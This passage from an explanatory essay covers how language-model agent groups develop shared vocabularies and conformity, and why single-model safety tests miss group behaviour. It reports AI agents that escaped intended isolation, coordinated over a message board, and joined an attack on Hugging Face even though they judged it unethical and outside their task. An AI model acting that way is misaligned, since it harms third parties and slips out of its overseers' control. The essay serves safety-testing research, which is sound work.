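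*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a model of magnets from physics to describe how strongly agents follow the majority. In tests of three language models in groups of 20 to 500, the agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while their own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to get stuck with an opinion that their members would reject individually.

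### "The ledger remembers"

In all these experiments, researchers set up a game whose only purpose was agreement. AI agents have since developed shared terms while doing other things. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town of the same name, where agents based on language models operate for weeks, remember past events, vote on proposals and manage resources. They built it because most tests of agents last only minutes or hours. The first study, described in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, had five towns of ten agents each, which differed only in the model behind the agents.

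A second study followed eight small populations. In the blog post *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, which reuses the title of the 2006 paper, the physicist Baronchelli (2026) gives two examples of terms that spread among the agents. Agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you. Agents used the second phrase more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). Nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

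Fernández de Lis (2026), in *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, reported that up to half the messages in some towns were unintelligible, under a headline about agents inventing a language to shut humans out. But Baronchelli says the study did not show that the agents had invented a whole new language or were hiding anything on purpose. Under other conditions, agents can create new languages. In *GlossoGen* (2026), capable models created non-English languages with their own grammar when they had a strict limit on message length and a chance to review their work together. Some weaker models could learn these languages but not create them.

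The agents that attacked Hugging Face also developed conventions. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They used the words HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared resources and avoid disrupting one another's work, though they still had conflicts. About 700 joined the attack. Baronchelli notes that the conventions helped the agents organize the attack but didn't cause it.

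He also cautions that neither case shows the sharp transition of the 2006 model. Each Emergence World town ran only once, so nobody knows how reliably such terms appear. The Hugging Face case differs even more from the Naming Game, in which agents meet in pairs and have no leader. The Hugging Face agents could all read a common message board, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. We would expect some agreement on terms under those conditions even without the theory.

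The best evidence from less controlled settings is *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (December 2026), which tracked new names in about 2.6 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different names for the same kind of object, as the Naming Game predicts when no name has an advantage. But it also predicts that everyone will eventually use the winning name, and most of the tracked names never spread that far.

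Copying may explain much of this. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied an earlier case, in which agents from the same OpenAI testing system left messages for one another on public wikis. Agents that only repeat what they read could spread a term without learning from successful and failed games. Future tests of the Naming Game should use copying as a baseline.

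### What a test of one model misses

Safety tests usually give one model a task and check its answer. Such a test would show no preference between Q and M in Llama 3.1. It would show a preference for "straight" in a model that chooses "gay" in groups, and even a test with five agents would miss that reversal.

A tester could also misjudge whether an agent will join something harmful. During the busiest period of the Hugging Face attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% quickly took part. METR and Redwood Research found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. An agent questioned alone might also call such an attack wrong, and the tester might conclude that it would refuse. One of the investigators, who had studied AI risk for years, titled her account of the incident *The Hugging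 Face attack surprised me*.

Testers can find some of these problems with a single model. They can give it a made-up history of failed games, or show it a message board where an attack is already under way. For the two-word game, 1,365 such histories cover every possibility. But an agent that works for days can have far more histories than anyone could check, and other agents write much of what it reads. So testers also need to run whole groups, at several sizes and more than once. Nobody yet knows how large those groups must be. Baronchelli points out that the ten-agent towns and the much larger group that attacked Hugging Face differ too much to place on a single curve.
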